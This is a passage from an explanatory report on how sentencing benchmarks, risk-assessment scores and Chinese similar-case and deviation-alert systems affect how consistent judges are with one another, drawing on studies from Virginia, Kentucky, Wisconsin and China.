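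Defense lawyers objected that the platform made typical sentences look too harsh. In 2021 the Defender Services Office, which supports federal defense lawyers, complained that the averages covered only prison sentences, not probation, fines or home confinement. Suppose ten defendants have the same crime, offense level and criminal history. Four receive probation and six go to prison for an average of 15 months. The platform would show an average of 15 months, but the average for all ten is 9 months if probation counts as zero. If a judge who would have given 9 months gives their own figure a weight of 0.7 and the platform's average a weight of 0.3, the sentence rises to 10.8 months.

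The Commission now offers a filter that counts probation as zero months, but the default average still covers only people sent to prison. That default suits a judge who has decided on prison and is choosing the length, but it can mislead one who is still considering probation. The platform does also show how many defendants avoided prison.

The averages also leave out defendants whose sentences a judge reduced because they helped prosecutors. Excluding them is reasonable if the benchmark is for someone who gave no such help. But *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, published by the law firm Carlton Fields, points to defendants who plead guilty and want to cooperate but have no useful information. Their cases may otherwise be just like the excluded ones.

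Small groups are a problem here too. The platform shows averages for as few as three people sent to prison, and it counts a life sentence as 470 months. If three defendants receive 60 months, 72 months and life, their average is about 201 months, while the median is 72 months. The platform shows both figures, but relying on the median would be safer.

The Commission's description of the platform does not report how many judges use it or whether their sentences have become more alike. The platform gives judges an average only for combinations of crime, offense level and record with at least three cases. Researchers could test its effect by comparing how the spread of sentences changed after 2021 in combinations just above and just below that cutoff. They would have to pool many combinations, since each contains only a few sentences.

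### One case from another court

Judges may also learn about past outcomes from a single case that a lawyer cites. In *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, Chen and Li (2018) tested whether such a case influences judges when it comes from a sister court, meaning one with no authority over them. In the summer of 2015, before China required judges to search for similar cases in some situations, Chen and Li surveyed judges in 19 courts across 10 regions and received 407 completed questionnaires.

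All the judges read about a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months. He often beat her, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. Chinese law lets judges reduce the punishment of a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser, but it does not define "long-term" or require a reduction. Chen and Li randomly chose 203 of the judges to read one more sentence, saying that a court in Henan Province had recently been lenient in a similar case where the couple had lived together for two months.

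| | Told of the Henan case | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 203 | 204 |
| Leniency provision applies | 161 | 145 |
| Does not apply | 32 | 51 |
| No answer | 10 | 8 |

Of the judges who answered, 83% of those who knew of the Henan case thought the woman was eligible for leniency, compared with 74% of the others. The difference of about 9 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.026), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points.

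The judges also became more consistent in how they read the law. Two judges chosen at random would have disagreed about 38% of the time without the Henan case and 28% with it. Disagreement fell because the Henan court took the majority view. If it had refused leniency and moved the judges 9 points the other way, they would have disagreed about 46% of the time.

The sentences themselves did not measurably change (p = 0.622). Judges who thought leniency applied gave shorter sentences, whether or not they knew of the Henan case. But the law permitted a reduction without requiring one, and Chen and Li suggest that some judges may have accepted that the woman was eligible for leniency but not felt sympathetic enough to grant it. Another possible reason is that the judges learned only that the Henan sentence was lenient, not how long it was, so they had no specific length to move toward. Chen and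 Li do not report whether the sentences varied more or less, or whether the 19 courts moved closer to one another.

Law students given the same questionnaire responded much as the judges did, which suggests that the judges did not follow another court because of their training or position. The effect was absent among judges who had not passed the bar exam. One judge told the researchers that some colleagues firmly believe cases should play no part in interpreting statutes. In a separate survey of 1,367 Chinese judges, 48.5% agreed that judges need not and should not rely on precedent.

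*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports a different experiment, in which law students who saw harsher past sentences gave harsher ones, but seeing lighter sentences had no significant effect. The students had little experience of sentencing, and lighter sentences may still have had an effect that the experiment did not detect. If judges responded only to harsher examples, a benchmark would narrow the spread of sentences less than if they responded to both, and it would raise the average. With a benchmark of 24 months and a weight of 0.3, the three judges who favor 12, 24 and 36 months would give 15.6, 24 and 36. Their average would rise to 25.2 months, and the variance would fall from 96 to 70 instead of 47.

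### Statistical precedent

Copus proposes using past outcomes to decide which cases deserve a second look. In American federal appeals courts, a panel of three judges usually decides each case, and in large courts the other judges don't have time to read most of the panels' decisions. Copus cites his earlier estimate that at least 40% of civil cases in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, could have ended differently before another panel.

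His "statistical precedent" is a model's estimate of how often the court would overturn a lower court's decision in a case like the present one. He derives two measures from it. The degree of error is the share of possible panels that would disagree with the decision. If only 10% of panels would overturn a ruling, a decision to overturn it has a degree of error of 90%. The degree of instability is the share of panels that would depart from the majority view. It peaks at 50%, when the outcome depends entirely on which judges hear the case.

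Copus built a model from 16,357 Ninth Circuit civil cases from 1996 to 2010 and tested it on 1,890 cases from the next two years. The model used facts such as the subject of the case, the lower court judge and whether each side had a lawyer. Given one decision that the court overturned and one that it upheld, the model gives the overturned decision a higher chance of being overturned about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

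The court's judges dissented more often from decisions that the model marked as unusual. Among published decisions with a degree of error above 70%, 29% had a dissent, compared with about 17% of all published decisions in the data. Later courts also criticized decisions with a high degree of error more often. A larger group of the court's judges reheard only three of 415 published decisions without a dissent, so an alert might draw attention to some cases that would otherwise be overlooked.

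Copus would have the court notify all its judges when a panel departs far from statistical precedent, so that they can comment or consider a rehearing. He would also publicly list unusual unpublished decisions, to discourage panels from hiding such decisions by leaving them unpublished. When the model's estimate is close to 50%, he recommends publishing an opinion by default, because judges evidently need clearer law. He does not want the estimate to guide the outcome, partly because the model uses legally irrelevant facts.

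An alert may still influence outcomes, and in this court it would have done so unevenly. In the first version of Copus's model, the estimated chance of an overturned decision ranged from 7% to 61%. The degree of error could therefore reach 93% for a panel that overturned a decision, but only 61% for one that upheld it. An alert set at 70% would have warned only about decisions to overturn. Panels that wanted to avoid alerts would have had a reason to uphold more lower court rulings, including wrong ones.

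The test shows that a model can find decisions that other judges are more likely to dispute. Copus applied the model only to past cases, so the test did not measure whether receiving the alerts would make judges more consistent.

### Feedback on a judge's own record

Judges rarely learn how their decisions compare with their colleagues'. *Judges on the Benchmark* (2023) proposes a method for telling them. For each judge, the researchers assemble a group of other judges' cases that match the judge's own on all recorded features, and compare the outcomes. The judges most inclined to incarcerate defendants were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than their colleagues in similar cases. For state prison alone, the gap was 5 points.

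A report on a judge's average severity addresses level noise but can miss pattern noise. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that their models of individual Harris County magistrates could provide more detailed feedback by showing two magistrates the kinds of defendants they would disagree about.

Testing whether feedback works requires a control group, because extreme judges tend to become less extreme even without feedback. Suppose 100 equally strict judges each decide 100 cases a year, and each has a 50% chance of jailing any defendant. The judge who jails the most will jail about 62 or 63 defendants, purely by luck. That judge will probably jail about 50 the next year, and a court that sent a warning in between might wrongly credit the warning.

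A trial in Texas was designed with such a control group. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, the economist Will Dobbie and colleagues planned to work with about 50 judges who set bail in felony cases in four counties, including Harris County. Half of the judges, chosen at random, would get public report cards and private feedback with personalized tips. The researchers would email these judges every month or two and record whether they opened the material. The registered plan, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, lists release and rearrest rates, on average and by race, as the main outcomes, but not the spread between judges.

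Dobbie has since said in a talk that telling judges about racial bias in their past release decisions did not change their behavior, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026). Most of the judges had misjudged the racial gap in their own release rates, so the information should have been new to them. Feedback about severity might work differently, since a judge can respond by releasing more or fewer people overall, without having to change how they treat one particular group.

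The Texas plan includes collecting records that identify the judge in each case, so researchers could check whether release rates moved closer together among the judges who received feedback. But with about 25 judges in each group, the difference would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of release rates were about a third lower with feedback than without it. A trial large enough to detect a change in the average release rate may therefore be too small to detect a worthwhile improvement in consistency.

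## Did risk scores narrow the differences between judges and counties?

By 2019, courts in 28 American states used risk scores at sentencing, as did some counties in at least seven others. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) attributes this growth to a desire for more efficient and consistent sentencing. Courts also use risk scores to set bail. But researchers have mostly measured averages, such as how many people judges jailed and how many of those people offended again, so the evidence on whether decisions became more alike across judges and counties is largely indirect.

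### How a score becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. All three depend on the defendant's age and criminal history. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights of the factors appear to come from a standard statistical model and to have been rounded so that officials can easily add up the points.

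A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these results into a recommendation, such as release on a signature or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this formula also reflects local conditions, such as a court system's resources and how much risk it will tolerate. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant identical scores but different recommendations. If every judge followed the advice, judges within each county would agree, but decisions would still differ between counties, as they would with separate local benchmarks.

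Virginia uses a simpler tool for nonviolent offenders. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison space, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 offenders and built a points score that predicts whether a person will receive a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier jail or prison terms. The commission then chose a cutoff that identified the 25% of offenders with the lowest scores.

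The tool covers people convicted of drug crimes, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets. If the score is below the cutoff, they check a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front page, just below the guideline range. The alternative is usually probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges can find the exact score on a later page, but it only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending.

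Virginia judges must give a written reason when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. For a low-risk offender, however, both the usual sentence and the alternative count as following the guidelines, so a judge can reject the alternative without explaining why. The tool therefore widened the range of sentences that comply with the guidelines. One judge could send a low-risk offender to prison while another gave the same person probation, and the state would record both as complying.

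### What the check box did in Virginia

Virginia introduced the tool statewide in July 2002, a year after a separate one for sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac analyzed felony sentences from July 1999 to June 2004, leaving out the courts that had taken part in an earlier pilot.

Researchers first compared offenders whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoff. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any sudden difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those just above the cutoff, who were not recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation clearly influenced some decisions, although judges followed it only 44% of the time. Prosecutors probably account for part of the effect, because most felony cases end in plea deals and both sides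 can see the score while they negotiate.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the tool's introduction, using offenders the tool did not cover to account for general trends. Average sentences and the share of people incarcerated did not change. Judges apparently treated an empty box as a reason to sentence more harshly, so longer sentences for higher-risk offenders canceled out the leniency toward low-risk ones. Reoffending did not fall either.

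The tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score offers some protection if a person they treated leniently commits another crime. This fits Albright's theory that judges face milder consequences for mistakes when they have followed a recommendation.

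Judges also followed the advice selectively. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older offenders to receive an alternative punishment. Unemployed people and women were also more likely to receive one. The preference for the young conflicts with the tool, in which youth raises the risk score substantially because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so these judges may have been applying an accepted legal principle that the score omits.

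The tool still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Judges can follow the advice selectively in this way without disagreeing with one another. If every judge is equally lenient toward a 20-year-old, the outcome doesn't depend on which judge hears the case. Differences between judges grow when only some of them depart from the advice, or when they depart from it for different reasons.

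### Did Virginia's judges become more alike?

Stevenson and Doleac did not test whether risk scores narrowed these differences. Their before-and-after comparison adjusts separately for each judge, which removes differences in average severity from the results. This makes the estimated average effect more reliable, but the estimate can't show whether harsh and lenient judges moved closer together. Researchers could test that with the same records by comparing how far apart judges' averages were before and after 2002, both for offenders the tool covered and for those it did not.

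The published figures give some reason to doubt that the recommendation made judges more consistent. Suppose judges would have given an alternative to 38% of low-risk offenders without the recommendation, and that it raised the figure by 6 points to the observed 44%. Two decisions drawn at random would then have differed 47% of the time without the recommendation and 49% with it. This is only a rough illustration, because the 6-point effect concerns incarceration near the cutoff. But a small push toward an outcome that most judges reject is unlikely to make their decisions more alike.

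Judges also differed widely in how much they used the tool. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered its results, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. As the earlier arithmetic showed, such uneven use narrows the differences between judges if the most severe and most lenient judges respond most, but can widen them if those judges ignore the advice. Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that the judges who responded most were unusually severe or lenient.

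Outside the larger counties, the differences between judges that the study could observe were effectively differences between counties. Stevenson and Doleac also mention research suggesting that judges more often followed a recommendation for an alternative, such as mental health treatment, where the county offered one. Two judges who trusted the tool equally might therefore have made different decisions because only one had a treatment program nearby.

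The tool's influence then faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have lost interest once the training sessions ended, or decided that they learned little from the score. In 2009, Virginia began to consider compliance with the guidelines when it reappointed judges, but this gave them no new reason to follow the tool's recommendation, since they counted as compliant whether or not they did.

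### Another reading of the Virginia cases

Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University, who led a study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny, reached the more favorable conclusion that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people who received a recommendation fell by almost a month on average.

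Both studies found that a recommendation helped the people who received it. Their results on incarceration probably differ because they measured different things. Suppose a court sentences 100 people a year, half of them low-risk, and jails 35 from each half. After it adopts a risk tool, it jails 32 of the low-risk people and 38 of the others. A study of low-risk offenders would find that the tool kept three people out of jail, while a study of all offenders would find no change in the total, which is still 70.

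The disagreement about reoffending is harder to resolve. Ho found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when the judge incarcerated the person instead. But judges may have incarcerated the people who worried them most, for reasons the score did not include, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence.

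Stevenson and Doleac's comparison near the cutoff avoids most of this problem and finds the opposite pattern. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. Some of them spent part of that time behind bars, where they had fewer chances to offend. The 14% and 25.7% therefore don't show that following the advice prevented crime.

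Ho also found that judges denied low-risk Black offenders an alternative more often than similar white offenders. As a result, Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive one, and their jail terms were about a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference among low-risk offenders, but among those above the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give Black offenders an alternative. They found no evidence that the tool had changed the racial gap in sentences statewide, but in the half of courts that responded most to it, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders.

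Ho reports that the tool made the treatment of men and women more equal. The Tulane figures compare groups of offenders rather than judges, and a change like this could make sentences fairer without making judges more consistent with each other. The 2024 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* also reports averages, and it finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. It also finds that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

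### Uneven use in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The 2011 law described earlier added a recommendation that judges require no money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The American Constitution Society calculated that the share of these defendants who went home before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

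The share who went home differs from the measure in Albright's study, which was whether judges required money bail. Some people who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, and others may have stayed in jail even without bail. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomized trial to look for ways to improve the Public Safety Assessment, similarly cautions that "release" describes the judge's decision and not always what happens to the defendant.

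Judges varied greatly in how often they followed the Kentucky recommendations. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding more than six in ten recommendations. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* describes a federal judge's finding that Harris County judges also departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations, as much as 66% of the time.

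Uneven use of risk scores can widen racial gaps even when the advice itself would narrow them. Stevenson and Doleac summarize two 2019 studies of bail, one by Stevenson and one by Albright. Both found that racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk assessment, mainly because some regions used it more than others.

A hypothetical state with two counties, North and South, shows how this can happen. Each county has 1,000 low-risk defendants, and the tool recommends releasing all of them without money bail. Judges in North start to follow most of the recommendations, while judges in South ignore them.

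| County | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before the advice (white, Black) | Released after the advice (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 40%, 35% | 80%, 80% |
| South | 500 | 500 | 40%, 35% | 40%, 35% |
| Whole state | 1,400 | 600 | 40%, 35% | 66%, 43% |

The racial gap disappears in North and stays the same in South, but across the state it grows from 5 points to 23 because most white defendants live in North, where judges follow the advice, while most Black defendants live in South, where they don't. The gap between the counties' overall release rates also grows, from 2 points to more than 42. If the judges in both counties had followed every recommendation, both gaps would have closed.

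In Kentucky, the selective overrides described earlier added to this regional effect. A court that wants to reduce racial gaps therefore has to compare how often judges follow the recommendations across counties, and across racial groups within each county.

The Kentucky research is more relevant to consistency than the Virginia studies because it examines how much use of the advice varied between judges and between places. But an adherence rate doesn't show how much the advice changed a judge's decisions. To find out whether the law narrowed or widened the differences between judges, researchers would need to compare the spread in their release rates before and after June 2011.

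Large local differences evidently remained in Kentucky. *Disparate Justice: Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail*, from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, reports that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to money bail.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the advice. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

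Staff assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people arrested in the first year. They focus on whether the judge required cash bail or only a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. Percentages calculated from Ben-Michael and colleagues' published case counts show what changed.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
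|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Seeing the advice raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. But more than nine-tenths of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Judges agreed with the advice in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report 70% as the rate for judges who saw it.

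The trial also gives a rough check of whether similar cases ended more alike. Among people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, two random decisions would have differed 25% of the time without the advice and 20% with it. Among those for whom it recommended cash bail, they would have differed about 50% of the time either way. The improvement appeared only where the advice matched what usually happened already, and it is small enough to be due to chance. These figures also measure differences between cases, not between judges.

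### Did the advice reduce mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens in the two groups of cases. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well, so if the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, correspondingly fewer people in that group must have faced unnecessary cash bail.

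In Imai and colleagues' analysis of new crimes, for example, 52.4% of all defendants received a signature bond and committed no new crime without the advice, compared with 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds for people who did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%. Altogether, the error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the advice, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher.

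Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation and also found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The results rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. The researchers also found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. In this court, following the tool more closely might have made decisions more uniform but also harsher than necessary.

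Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the advice made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. If these effects are real, the tool widened the difference in how judges treated men and women in Dane County, whereas Ho found that Virginia's tool narrowed the difference there.

The trial provides no evidence about differences between judges. It is unclear whether more than one judge took part, because both teams usually write of "the judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the advice. Even if several did, the published results cover only average decisions and errors, not how far apart the judges were with and without the printout.

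Randomly assigning cases has another drawback, which the Philadelphia bail experiment avoided by randomly assigning judges instead of cases. Judges may apply what they learn from the printouts to cases without them, so the trial could understate the tool's effect. To limit such problems, the researchers used only each person's first case and assumed that advice in one case did not affect decisions in others.

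### Which judges improve on the algorithm

When judges override a recommendation, some may be correcting the tool's mistakes while others are adding their own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that tried to tell these two groups apart among 62 judges making bail decisions. The judges received cases at random, so differences in their results could not simply reflect easier or harder caseloads.

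Some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. To find out how, the researchers searched the case reports for details missing from the original data, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and an address in another state. When they added these details to a model that predicted each judge's decisions, its predictions improved for the successful judges but got worse for the unsuccessful ones. This suggests that the successful judges used this information more systematically.

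The two groups also responded to different facts. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people from other states, although an out-of-state address was a poor predictor of whether someone would cause trouble. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this evidence as only suggestive because there were few judges.

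These are differences in how judges rank defendants, or pattern noise, and they persisted even though the judges had the same kind of algorithmic advice. The study compares the accuracy of judges' overrides, not how much the judges would have differed without the tool. It does show a possible drawback of requiring every judge to follow the advice. Judges would disagree less, but the successful ones could no longer act on what they noticed in the case reports.

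### Why the simulated gains did not appear

Much of the early optimism about risk scores came from a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine learning model to predict whether defendants would miss court or commit a crime before trial. They estimated that if the model had made the release decisions, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

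Kleinberg and colleagues also found evidence of inconsistency. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk, not just the highest. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have prevented more crime than the judges did. Such a model reproduces what judges usually do without much of the variation from case to case, so its better results suggest that some of that variation was harmful.

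The simulation measured differences between judges, but it could not test whether advice would reduce them, because it replaced the judges' decisions with the model's. If every court used the same model and cutoff, and every judge obeyed, two people with the same score would always get the same result. But in practice, judges followed Virginia's recommendation for an alternative punishment less than half the time, and releases in Kentucky rose only about a ninth as much as they would have if judges had always followed the recommendations.

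Other reasons for the disappointing results have little to do with whether judges followed the scores. Sentencing judges care about aims besides preventing crime, as Virginia judges showed by being lenient with young offenders. The judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data, by contrast, were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Reoffending is also hard to predict. When Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine learning model for Virginia, it sorted offenders about as well as the state's simple checklist, and neither explained more than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

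It might not be desirable for judges to always follow the algorithm, even where only risk matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Rambachan, who reanalyzed Kleinberg and colleagues' data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases those judges got wrong improved the results. Letting it decide every case improved or worsened them, depending on how one weighs jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who then cause trouble.

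Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 studies and found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

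These pooled results are also averages, and an average can stay the same while consistency changes. If a tool moved one judge's jailing rate from 20% to 28% and another's from 40% to 32%, the gap between them would shrink from 20 percentage points to 4. The average would stay at 30%, so a study that measured only the average would find no effect.

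## What happens when courts show similar cases and flag departures?

Chinese judges often have less freedom to ignore past outcomes than Virginia judges had to ignore a risk score, which they could do without telling anyone. In some kinds of case, Chinese judges must search for similar judgments, and in some courts software alerts the judge or the judge's superiors when a draft judgment differs from those in similar cases. China is therefore the largest example of advice that is optional in principle but comes with supervision. Malaysia has tried a simpler tool that recommends sentences for a few crimes.

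### When judges must search

Some Chinese courts once had rules against citing earlier decisions in judgments. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, began publishing Guiding Cases, decisions it selects and edits for other courts to follow. Since July 2020 it has also required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations. The duty is limited because judges don't have time to search in every case, according to China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020).

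Under the 2020 rules, judges must search when they disagree about the law and plan to refer the case to a meeting of colleagues or to the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body. They must also search when no clear or uniform legal rule exists, when a court leader supervising the case asks for it, and whenever a search seems necessary. Rules from 2021, which Yuan quotes in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, also require a search when a case is complex, when it may affect social stability, or when a party cites a Guiding Case or a Supreme People's Court judgment.

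The legal scholar Lu Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, describes how the 2020 rules rank the results.

| Rank | Cases | What the judge should do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding Cases | Consult and follow them |
| 2 | Other Supreme People's Court judgments, and "typical cases" it has published | May use them as a reference |
| 3 | Judgments and reference cases from the province's high court | May use them as a reference |
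| 4 | Judgments of the court above, and of the judge's own court | May use them as a reference |

A judge who finds a similar case at one rank doesn't have to search the ranks below it. Except when searching Guiding Cases, the judge should look first at cases from the past three years.

This order affects which differences the search can reduce. The first two ranks are national, so they give every court the same benchmark. But there were only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024, and Yuan, a law student who interned in three courts, rarely found a relevant one. If no other Supreme People's Court judgment fits, judges turn to decisions of their own province's high court. That can make judges within a province more alike without bringing the provinces closer together, as in the earlier example of two courts with separate averages.

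In Yuan's experience, the judge's assistant or an intern does most of the searching. The report usually copies the reasoning of earlier cases without explaining how it applies to the new one. It goes into an internal file that the parties can't see, so they can't object that the court compared their case with the wrong ones.

### Recommended sentences and deviation alerts

Many courts also have software that finds similar cases. Shanghai's "206" system goes further and recommends sentences. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with the technology company iFlyTek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution offices and police advised the developers, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). The system extracts facts and punishments from past criminal cases and learns to predict the sentence in a new one. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms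 Meet Justice*, report that it considers over 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

Other courts use simpler tools. In a drunk-driving case, for example, the judge selects facts such as the driver's blood alcohol level, and the software displays the average sentence in similar cases.

A deviation alert comes after the judge has chosen a sentence. The high court of China's Jiangsu province has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the actual one. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* describes systems that send such warnings to the judge's superiors, mainly in criminal cases, and prompt them to start a review.

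Alerts should affect the spread of sentences differently from a benchmark that every judge sees. Suppose a system predicts 24 months and issues an alert when a sentence differs from that by more than 30%, so that anything from 16.8 to 31.2 months passes. Three judges favor 12, 24 and 36 months. If the outer two move just enough to avoid an alert, the variance falls from 96 to about 35. But judges who favor 18, 24 and 30 months would not trigger an alert, and their sentences would still differ by up to a year.

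Such alerts would curb extreme sentences but not reduce ordinary disagreement. The Philadelphia bail grid did roughly the opposite, since it made typical bail amounts more alike but left some very large departures. The system also can't flag a court as harsh if its standard for a normal sentence comes from that court's own past sentences.

### Are judges free to disagree?

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) state that AI may never decide a case in place of a judge and that its results are "for supplemental references only". Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. But the *Opinions* also encourage courts to develop software that warns of deviations. Closing a window of suggested cases wouldn't stop such a warning from reaching a judge's superior.

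Some news reports describe a much stricter rule. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Supreme People's Court requires judges to follow the AI's advice or explain in writing why they did not. The Decoder relied on Chen's South China Morning Post article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, which described a paper by the director of the court's information center and his colleagues.

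*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Jianfeng Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists the recommendation of similar cases among several kinds of "intelligent assistance". It mentions no duty to follow the recommendations or to justify rejecting them, so it does not support the claim that such a duty exists. The 2022 Opinions contradict such a duty because they give users the right to refuse AI assistance.

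Chinese judges have written duties concerning past cases, whether a person or a program found them. Judges who have to search for similar cases must report the results. If their proposed judgment conflicts with a Guiding Case or a Supreme People's Court judgment, they should suggest that a meeting of judges in their division discuss it. The press reports may have confused these duties with a duty to obey the software.

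Local practice can be stricter than the national rules. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo reports, based on fieldwork and court documents, that judges who receive a deviation alert must justify the departure to court leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Luo does not say how many courts work this way.

| What the judge departs from | What the judge has to do |
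|---|---|
| An AI recommendation | Nothing, under the 2022 Opinions |
| An ordinary similar case | Report the search, if one was required |
| A Supreme People's Court judgment | Also suggest a discussion among judges |
| A Guiding Case | The same, and give reasons in the judgment if a party cited it |
| The outcome expected by an alert system | Depends on the court, but may include justifying the departure to court leaders |

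The discussion among judges is an obstacle to departures. Yuan reports that these meetings are generally very cautious about supporting a departure from a Guiding Case or a Supreme People's Court judgment. A judge with a heavy caseload may prefer to follow the earlier case and avoid the meeting. McLaughlin and Spiess included this kind of personal burden in their model, although here the judge bears it even if the departure turns out to be right.

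### What 10,000 judgments show

Lu Xu collected 10,105 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, that mentioned guiding cases or a search for similar cases. Many referred to other kinds of published cases. After removing these and combining linked judgments, Xu had 806 cases involving Guiding Cases and 2,883 involving similar-case searches.

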